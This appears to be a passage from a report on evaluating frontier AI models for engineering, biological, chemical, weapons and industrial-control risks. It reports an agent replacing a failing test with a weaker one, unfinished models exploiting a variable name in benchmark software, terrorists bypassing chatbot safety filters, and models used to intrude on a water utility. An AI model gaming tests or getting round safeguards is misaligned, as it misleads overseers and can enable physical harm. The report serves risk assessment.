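A simulation solves the problem in its input file, even if that problem doesn't match the real one. Suppose an agent spreads the camera's 50-newton load evenly along the arm instead of applying it at the end. The simulation runs normally and gives a stress of 56 megapascals, half the correct value. The agent then thins the arm to 2 millimetres to save weight, and the calculated stress rises to 125 megapascals, which still looks safe. The real stress would be 250 megapascals, enough to start bending the arm permanently.

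A coarse mesh can have a similar effect. Tosca's best plate had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on its own mesh and 109.4 on a finer one, because the optimiser had created a sharp step that the larger elements couldn't resolve. A simulation can also go beyond the range of its material data. In Tosca's run from the original stent, strain in one element reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the test data. The simulation assumed that stress stopped rising beyond that value, so the excess strain didn't add to the stress that Tosca was minimising.

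Optimisation makes these errors more dangerous. An error in a single simulation affects the assessment of one design, but an optimiser compares many designs and keeps those that score best, even if they do so only because of the error.

An agent can also weaken a test while trying to repair it. In FunCADBench, a 1.4-second test of a ratchet screwdriver under load gave invalid numbers. Grok replaced it with a 0.2-second test that ran properly, but the screwdriver's bit hardly moved and Grok never repeated the original checks. It did describe the result as a basic test and didn't claim the screwdriver worked.

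An experienced engineer can catch such mistakes with a quick hand calculation. For the bracket, it gives a stress of 111 megapascals instead of the simulation's 56, so the engineer would look for the reason. Adding up the forces at the bolts would not reveal the badly placed load, because the total is still 50 newtons. Engineers also repeat a simulation with a finer mesh and check whether the deformed shape makes sense. A novice sees a coloured picture and a stress below the limit, which look much the same whether the set-up is right or wrong.

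Agents can do some of this checking themselves. At the end of the stent run, Astra recommended a finer mesh and further tests of the supports, and warned that its results did not establish resistance to fracture or fatigue. The user still has to judge whether such a warning matters and what to do about it. None of these four studies compared the results of novices and experts using agents, so they don't measure uplift. They suggest that agents make it much easier to run a simulation, but help less with judging whether the results are reliable.

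A novice is much better off starting from a set-up that an expert has checked. When researchers supplied the simulation of the single bend, even Qwen 3.5 lowered the strain by about 10% in both sessions it completed.

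## Biology and chemistry

Outside cybersecurity, developers and independent evaluators have tested for dangerous capabilities most in biology. Much biological work is dual-use, since advice that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help an attacker. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

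OpenAI chooses its biology tests according to whom a model might help. Its High threshold concerns novices who want to make a known severe threat, so the tests for it cover troubleshooting failed experiments. Its Critical threshold concerns experts developing a new threat, or a model that does the whole job without people, so the tests for it cover prediction and design. Trials with people are rarer because they need a laboratory and weeks of work.

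### Questions about failed experiments

In a troubleshooting question, the model is given a laboratory procedure and its disappointing result, and must identify what went wrong. OpenAI compares the model's score with a pass mark. In three of its four tests, the mark is higher than the scores of about 80% of experts. In the fourth, which tests unwritten know-how, the mark is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

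| Test | Questions | Pass mark (%) | Astra (%) | Astra, refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, some with images | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Experts' own protocols | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passed three of the four tests once refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. Surprisingly, Astra failed the test on well-known published protocols but passed the one on unpublished protocols that experts wrote from their own practice. Both tests require short written answers, so the format doesn't explain the difference.

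The last column is an upper bound because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, and Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Under this method, a model that refused every question would score 100%. In the know-how test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the mark. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training, not to new ability.

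SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied the virology questions and also ran its own test of Astra. Excluding questions the model refused to answer, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But SecureBio (2026) had already found in April that the older GPT-5.5 beat every expert on its knowledge tests, so we learn little from a few more points on such questions.

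Laboratory scientists have to work out for themselves which questions to ask. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the start-up Gamow Labs, tested this by giving agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asking them to choose the next step. Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%), and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The marking may be harsh, because it is based on what the laboratory actually decided, and a different plan might have been just as sensible. Still, the pattern resembles the results of the mechanism tests, where Astra did much better once the harness specified what to test.

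OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another such benchmark in November, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI used raw data because charts selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of daily laboratory work.

### Predicting unpublished results

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI mostly asks models to predict unpublished results of real experiments, which the models can't have memorised. One test concerns the protein shell, or capsid, of a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The model receives measurements of how well 5,000 variants of the shell package their contents, and can write programs to analyse the data. It then predicts the results for another 1,100 variants. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the real results. A simple method using a freely available protein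 model scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600.

Another test uses 411 variants of a human protein, each with a single change. The model sees the measured activity of about half of them and predicts the rest. The score here is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A model that predicted the average every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. Its total squared error was 40% lower than if it had always predicted the average.

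A third test is about how well certain viral proteins allow entry into cells from different mammals, and uses results from an experiment with viruses that could not reproduce. In the fourth, the model predicts mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. Astra did not meet the threshold on either test.

All four tests are proxies, meaning safer tasks that should require some of the same skills as the dangerous ones. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the proxy is good. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

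Design is harder to score, because somebody has to make the new molecule and measure it. OpenAI used to ask models to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and used other AI models to estimate the binding. It is retiring that test because a higher score might only mean that the model had learned to reproduce the errors of the models doing the estimating. The same problem arises when an engineering optimiser exploits an error in a simulation.

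OpenAI is also retiring a test in which one of five candidate proteins bound to its target. OpenAI didn't tell the models how many would bind, but some unfinished versions inferred the number from a variable name in the test software. A model with that information would average 20% by guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, scored 7.6%, and Astra scored zero.

### From Sol to Astra in two fields

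OpenAI and its outside testers gave Sol and Astra many of the same tests, so comparing the two models' results gives a rough check on whether capabilities carry over from cybersecurity. The cyber results in the first two rows come from Irregular, and the last three biology results come from SecureBio.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
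| Cyber: long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Cyber: working out how compiled programs function, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Biology: capsid packaging | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: cell entry | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Biology: protein function | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Biology: reproducing published biology models | 69% | 83% |
| Biology: knowledge of human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology: specialist knowledge | 67.6% | 61.6% |

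The sizes of score changes aren't comparable across benchmarks, but the directions are clear enough. All three cyber scores rose substantially, while the biology scores include two rises, a fall and three results that hardly changed. Even in cybersecurity, most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

These results are evidence against the idea that whatever made Astra a better hacker also made it better at every technical task, but they are compatible with transfer between closely related tasks. Reproducing a published biology model is largely programming, since the agent reads a paper, writes the code and trains the model, and Astra's score on that task rose by 14 points. Its score on specialist knowledge, which depends much less on programming, fell by 6 points.

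But predicting capsid packaging also involves writing code, and Astra's score on that task did not improve. Perhaps both AI models fitted much the same statistical model to the same 5,000 measurements. Better programming can't extract information that the data doesn't contain, and noise in the original experiment limits the accuracy of any prediction. In that case, the score would stay flat even if Astra had become better at biology.

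Specialised data may also matter more in biology than general ability. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A fairly small model can do this sort of work if its training data is detailed enough. A general-purpose model that has mainly improved at coding might therefore be little better at biology.

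The two gains are also less certain than they look. Astra's 0.40 for protein function comes from a version that can refuse requests. The helpful-only version, which should do at least as well, scored 0.35, so the improvement over Sol may be nearer 0.05 than 0.10. The 14-point gain in reproducing biology models was measured on six tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported an average of 82% for Sol on the same benchmark, 13 points above its score in the later comparison. If the choice of tasks or model version can change a score that much, the gain could be much smaller on another set of tasks.

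A single step from one model to the next is also a small sample. The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, raised the specialist knowledge score by about nine points, so biology capabilities sometimes improve along with general ones.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused the cyber gains. OpenAI had already trained an earlier model directly to find software flaws, and it may have done more of this with Astra. If it did, the uneven scores would mainly show that targeted training had little effect outside its own field. If it didn't, they would suggest that general progress in coding carries over to hacking much more easily than to biology.

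### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people mentioned earlier. The participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on tasks that represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

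One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safeguard classifiers switched off. Neither group received instructions for the tasks, and both had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models either greatly reducing or greatly increasing people's chances of success.

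The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The model group made more partial progress. More of its members reached each of the 22 tracked steps except one, and 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Even so, it suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to triple a novice's chances at a typical task.

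Growing cells takes manual skill and the ability to judge whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet novices did much better at it than the researchers expected. They struggled more with assembling DNA, which includes analysing sequences on a computer to choose the right pieces. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

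### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, published a reanalysis of how much of the failure was due to the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It used the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

People's hands-on skill may have been better than the original study suggested. The study counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right DNA pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA correctly, which made lack of hands-on skill seem like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempts, so the success rate at the bench may have been 12 out of 29, or 41%.

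If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who had one, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful in the lab. Most people with a correct plan still failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. Poorly written questions also affected the mid-2025 models much more than the 2026 models, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but the reanalysis can't show how much.

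Better models don't automatically improve their users' performance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-based study from February 2026, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with scientific training did coding and agent tasks. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices with help from models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. Experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, but some of the gap between the novices and the models probably arose because people asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

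In the laboratory trial, too, heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what good technique and healthy cells look like.

### Experiments run by robots

Someone with access to an automated laboratory needs less manual skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it helped design more than 36,000 experiments on making a fluorescent protein without living cells. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cost fell to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698.

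People still made many of the important decisions, including choosing the problem and setting the limits within which GPT-5 could vary the recipe. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools while also improving the DNA template and the cell extract. Because these all changed at once, nobody can say how much of the saving was due to the model. With internet access, GPT-5 could also find the paper that described the record it was trying to beat.

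Like chip design, the experiment suited a model because it gave numerical feedback, in this case a result for every recipe the laboratory tested. It produced about 150,000 data points in six rounds over six months. A novice whose cell culture fails gets far less feedback and may not know what to measure.

### Chemistry

OpenAI rates biology and chemistry as a single category and uses its biology tests to judge both. It prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a biology score predicts ability in chemistry. A chemist has to know how to deal with impurities, low yields and reactions that overheat, and predicting how a virus enters a cell requires little of that knowledge.

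A future model could become much better at planning chemical syntheses without scoring higher on the biology tests. Astra's safeguards already apply to chemistry because its High rating covers the whole category. But if a model were close to the Critical level, OpenAI might overlook a chemical advance that required stronger safeguards, unless its experts found it while trying to draw out harmful answers.

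Models with greater general ability tend to score higher on WMDP's questions about hazardous chemistry, but the novice trial shows that there can be a large gap between good answers and success in the lab.

A joint rating can also hide how much chemistry a developer has tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Developers would disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time, with that standard.

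Researchers could measure uplift in chemistry directly by adapting the novice trial. They would ask people with and without access to a model to make a harmless compound, then measure how much each person produced and how pure it was.

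## From technical skill to physical harm

Most engineering help is harmless, whoever receives it. It becomes a concern when it removes an obstacle that was keeping someone from causing serious injury or damage.

The path from skill to harm has six steps. An attacker needs knowledge of how something works, a design, materials, a way to manufacture the parts, tests to show whether the result works, and an opportunity to use it. The chance of completing all six is:

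P(harm) = P(knowledge) × P(design) × P(materials) × P(manufacture) × P(testing) × P(use)

Each factor is the chance of completing one step after completing those before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance at each of the other steps. The overall chance is about 0.6%. If a model guarantees success at the knowledge and design steps, the overall chance rises to 2.5%. That fourfold increase matters if many people are trying, but 39 out of 40 attempts would still fail. Unless the materials become easier to get, the overall chance can't exceed 20%, however much the model helps with the other steps.

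An attacker can either make a harmful object or take control of existing machinery. The six steps are very different in the two cases.

| Step | Making a harmful object | Taking control of machinery | What a model can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How the object works | How the site's network and equipment work | Searching, translating, explaining |
| Design | Drawings and control software | A plan and attack code | Drafting and revising |
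| Materials | Often scarce or legally controlled | A computer and a connection | Planning, but not supply |
| Manufacture | Making and assembling parts | Already done by the owner | Instructions and machine files |
| Testing | Trials of the finished object | Trial and error on the network | Simulation and fault-finding |
| Use | Transport and delivery | Sending commands | Planning; for machinery, nearly the whole step |

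### Conventional weapons and drones

Terrorist groups usually prefer guns, homemade explosives and vehicles because these are cheap and effective, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They seldom invent technology but do adopt what others have developed, and some now use chatbots.

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that both of its factions had set up AI units and that ISIS instructors had taught commanders to bypass the chatbots' safety filters, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The factions used the chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosive devices. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier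 AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that fighters asked the chatbots how to use weapons they had just seized and improve explosives carried by drones.

A seized weapon is a special case because somebody else has already designed, made and tested it. The new owner lacks knowledge, which a model can supply by translating and explaining the manual. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes such a scenario in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026). He wants developers to tighten their safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts.

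Advice is much less useful when people still have to learn a physical skill. One Boko Haram faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eight of them managed the jump, and eighteen died in training.

Juelich's interviews show that an armed group found the models useful, but they don't show how much worse the group would have done with only search engines and manuals. The interviews describe use since 2023, so much of the evidence may concern models far weaker than Astra. Some scholars regard terrorist use of AI as experimental and the risk as overstated, while more recent research describes a real increase in what groups can do, according to GNET (2026), an academic network that studies extremism and technology.

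Individual attackers have used chatbots too. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, investigators' logs show that the attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police. Nobody can tell from the logs whether he would have failed without its help.

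Brobst argues that knowledge often decides how deadly an attack is. He compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five by his count, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. The attacks also differed in materials and opportunity. The Oklahoma case supports his claim, but the bombers got their knowledge from military training and books, which shows that determined people could find it long before chatbots.

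Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested models more systematically. It gave 27 of them almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist use. Around a third of the answers offered usable help beyond what is easy to find online. By contrast, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that an open model gave no useful military or insurgent knowledge in a much narrower test by its developers, even after they had removed its refusals. Both tests assessed the models' answers without having people try to use them.

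No developer or government appears to have published a controlled trial of whether a frontier model helps people build or use conventional weapons, including armed drones. The CAD benchmarks can't substitute for such a trial, because a drone that inspects roofs and one that carries explosives share much of their engineering. A high score would show that a model can design a drone, which many hobbyists can already do.

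### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms. A radiological weapon only exposes people to radioactive material, so it needs far less engineering. The largest public test of AI help with either is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They asked 527 people without expert knowledge to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots.

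One group planned with ordinary internet search. Another used an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third planned with search and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded each part of a plan as if the earlier parts had succeeded, without knowing who had used the model. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

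| Type of plot | Model's instruction rated expert-level (%) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69 | No |
| Biological | 19 | No |
| Radiological | 68 | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26 | No |

The experts rated the model's instruction almost equally highly for the chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count. Good instruction adds little if people can find enough of it elsewhere, or if it doesn't help with the hard part of the job.

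Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the radiological result, and updated its content filter. In a second test, the model stayed below the limits. This shows that safeguards can reduce the help a novice gets, though the model may still have the underlying knowledge.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the results depend on how well experts can judge a plan on paper, and the experts may be too generous. On average, they gave the radiological plans at least a 23% chance of successful delivery, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%) in a historical database got as far as using the material. Either people with a model plan much better than real plotters, or plans look more feasible on paper than they are.

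The nuclear part of the study covers only how someone might acquire and move nuclear material. It doesn't cover designing or building a weapon, and no public test appears to do so. Governments may have tested this in secret, since a detailed public report would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rise in engineering ability has made frontier models more useful for nuclear weapon design.

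### Taking control of existing machinery

Someone who breaks into a factory's control system can use the factory's equipment and does not need their own. Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that monitors and controls machines and physical processes, such as the controllers that run pumps and motors and the screens operators use to watch them.

Attacks on operational technology (OT) already do physical damage. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in about six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The attacks show that the last steps to physical harm are possible without AI, so a model that shortens the earlier steps could make such attacks more frequent.

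Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and consulting company, tested how much frontier models can shorten them. Its study of 6 October 2026 used two unnamed models in an isolated laboratory built to resemble a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that operators told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

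The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it. When a model changed the wrong version of an operator display, it detected that nothing had happened, found the right version and tried again. Agents repair a CAD script in the same way, by checking the result, correcting the error and trying again.

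People had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect before the models went ahead. The test therefore shows what a model can do under supervision, but not how often an unsupervised one would break something by accident, set off an alarm or stop the machine it was trying to use.

Most of the methods were ordinary. The models relied largely on default passwords and on built-in commands, which many industrial devices accept without checking who sent them. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but it would usually have taken several specialists days of work.

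Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote motor start. The models often found a way around such defences, but a setting that someone has to change by hand at the machine is still a useful obstacle, because better code can't always get past it.

Eight successes out of eight is a small result. Even if the objectives were a random sample of similar jobs, a model with a true success rate of 69% would complete all eight about 5% of the time. But Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the laboratory, and it sells products that defend against AI attackers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* says the work needs independent replication. Such testing may become easier with Stormbreaker, a government testbed for AI models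 in power and industrial systems, described in the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

A larger test looked only at planning. Frenos, another security company, gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems. The three best produced workable attack plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts the same three models' rate of full success at only 18% to 32%.

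Frontier models are strongest at the part of an attack that comes before reaching the machinery. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AISI, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened office network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards disabled and no security staff responding.

Breaking into a plant's systems takes cyber skill, but doing serious damage can also take engineering knowledge, because the plant has safety devices and its operators can often shut equipment down by hand. An attacker who doesn't understand the industrial process may only cause a nuisance. If frontier models get better at reading engineering documents and simulating physical systems, they could shorten the engineering work too, so their progress in engineering may make an existing cyber ability more dangerous. Booz Allen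 moved equipment under controlled conditions and did not try to measure damage to a working plant.

### What happened at a Mexican water utility

A real intrusion went less far than the laboratory test. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

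The attacker had already entered the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, identified it as important without being told about such systems, and chose its login page as a way in. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial controls.

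Dragos concluded that the models had contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment, but they sped up the work and identified a target the attacker hadn't been looking for. Developing the attack tools took hours, where Dragos would have expected days or weeks. Dragos based that estimate on its experience of earlier intrusions, not on a comparison group, but it agrees with what Booz Allen saw in its laboratory.

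A password that Claude couldn't guess was enough to stop this attempt. But the attack predates Astra by more than half a year, and a model that can find unknown flaws may not need the password.

### Do materials and factories keep engineering safer?

Many people who worry about AI-assisted hacking worry less about AI-assisted engineering, because a design has to be built before it can cause harm. United Nations and European Union work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism supports this view. GNET notes that this work stresses attackers' need for expertise, controlled substances, suitable facilities and a means of delivery. A model can help directly with only some of these.

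Copying is another difference. The total cost of making several copies of anything is:

total cost = development cost + number of copies × cost per copy

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a model that halves the cost of developing an attack program nearly halves the attacker's total cost, however often they use the program. Physical machines also cost money to build. If a machine costs $100,000 to develop and $2,000 to build each time, halving the development cost saves 49% for someone who wants one machine, but only 2.4% for someone who wants a thousand. Building costs therefore offer good protection against large numbers of home-made machines, but much less against a single one.

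Physical work also takes time and leaves traces, whereas a failed exploit can disappear from the screen in a second. A supplier may ask what an order is for, and a neighbour may hear a test.

The strongest challenge to this argument comes from *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which disputes the idea that weapons work depends on unwritten know-how that people can learn only from a mentor. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive without a mentor. His case shows that lacking a mentor doesn't stop everyone, but not how many others tried and failed. In the novice laboratory trial, most people with a correct plan for assembling DNA still didn't succeed.

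Cheap manufacturing also weakens the argument, because an attacker no longer needs to own a factory. A contract manufacturer will make parts from a file, as one did in less than a month for the voice-controlled device that Astra designed. But the manufacturer sees the drawings and can ask questions or refuse the job, and export-control law may require a licence for some goods and designs. These checks work best when a part has an unusual purpose, because a workshop can learn very little about a machine from a drawing of an ordinary bracket.

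An attacker with a 3D printer doesn't need an outside workshop to make the parts, so nobody else sees the design file. But printed plastic is weaker than metal, so a design that works on screen may break. The printer doesn't supply controlled materials, and somebody still has to assemble and test the result. No public trial seems to compare how many people can produce a working printed mechanism with and without a frontier model.

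Simulation let Astra improve a stent design without building a prototype along the way. If simulation replaced seven of the ten physical trials in a secret project, the attacker would save most of the expense and run seven fewer trials that someone might notice. However, an attacker who sets up the simulation incorrectly may not find out until the object fails.

Contract manufacture, 3D printing and simulation make it easier to build or test a design, but they do almost nothing to make materials easier to obtain. The physical argument is therefore strongest for nuclear and radiological weapons, whose essential material is scarce and closely controlled. It is weaker for drones, which people can build from widely sold parts, and weakest for industrial machinery that is already running and connected to a network.

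### Novices, armed groups and states

Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded skilled people from their trial. They reasoned that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would do little to show whether a model enables people who couldn't plan one before. That makes sense for a test of novices, but it assumes that help matters only if someone could not have managed without it. A skilled group can also use a model to work faster, reach a better design or do without a specialist it couldn't recruit.

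A novice faces several difficult steps at once. A model may provide the necessary knowledge, but the person may still lack materials, a workshop and practice. A large improvement in written plans can therefore produce hardly any improvement in outcomes.

An armed group like Boko Haram is better placed than a lone beginner. It has weapons, money, people and somewhere to experiment, and it is willing to lose fighters in training. Technical knowledge may be the main thing it lacks, in which case the same answer from an AI model would help the group more. Controlled trials provide almost no evidence about groups of this kind.

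States already have materials, factories and test sites, so physical obstacles offer little protection against them. They also have engineers and simulation software, which limits what a model can add. If design takes one year of a five-year weapons programme, a model that halves the design time shortens the programme by only 10%. The gain would be larger if engineers had to redesign the weapon after every test, because the model would save time on each redesign. OpenAI's chip project suggests that models can speed up design, but no government has published an estimate for weapons work.

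In attacks on industrial systems, models may help people who fall between these groups. The attacker at the Mexican utility could run a large intrusion but showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. Within hours of the attacker entering the office network, Claude had supplied enough of that knowledge to identify the right server.

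## Which fields developers' safety rules cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the twelve lists mechanical design, engineering simulation or conventional weapons as a separate field.

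### How a field becomes restricted

A developer restricts a field in four steps, which OpenAI's treatment of cybersecurity illustrates. The first step is to name a harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In cybersecurity, it fears that attackers could automate their work and launch so many attacks that defenders lose ground.

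The company then sets capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a new way with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

Next, OpenAI chooses tests. It sets pass marks for the automated ones in advance. Slower checks, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials, help show whether the automated scores mean what they seem to. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, so a score above the mark isn't decisive on its own.

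Finally, OpenAI lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm, picks a safeguard for each and decides how well that safeguard must work. The committee makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

A threshold also needs a baseline. To reach OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, a model must give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, it captures a large gain even when the gain builds up in small steps. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task with the 2021 tools, and three successive models raise the figure to 14%, 18% and 22%. Each 4-point increase may look too small to matter, but the third model's figure is 12 percentage points above the 2021 baseline.

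### The fields on each list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with catastrophic results.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. In Anthropic's example, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. CB-1, by contrast, concerns how many people could make a known weapon.

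Anthropic's other two thresholds concern the automation of research and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1, which adds a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields.

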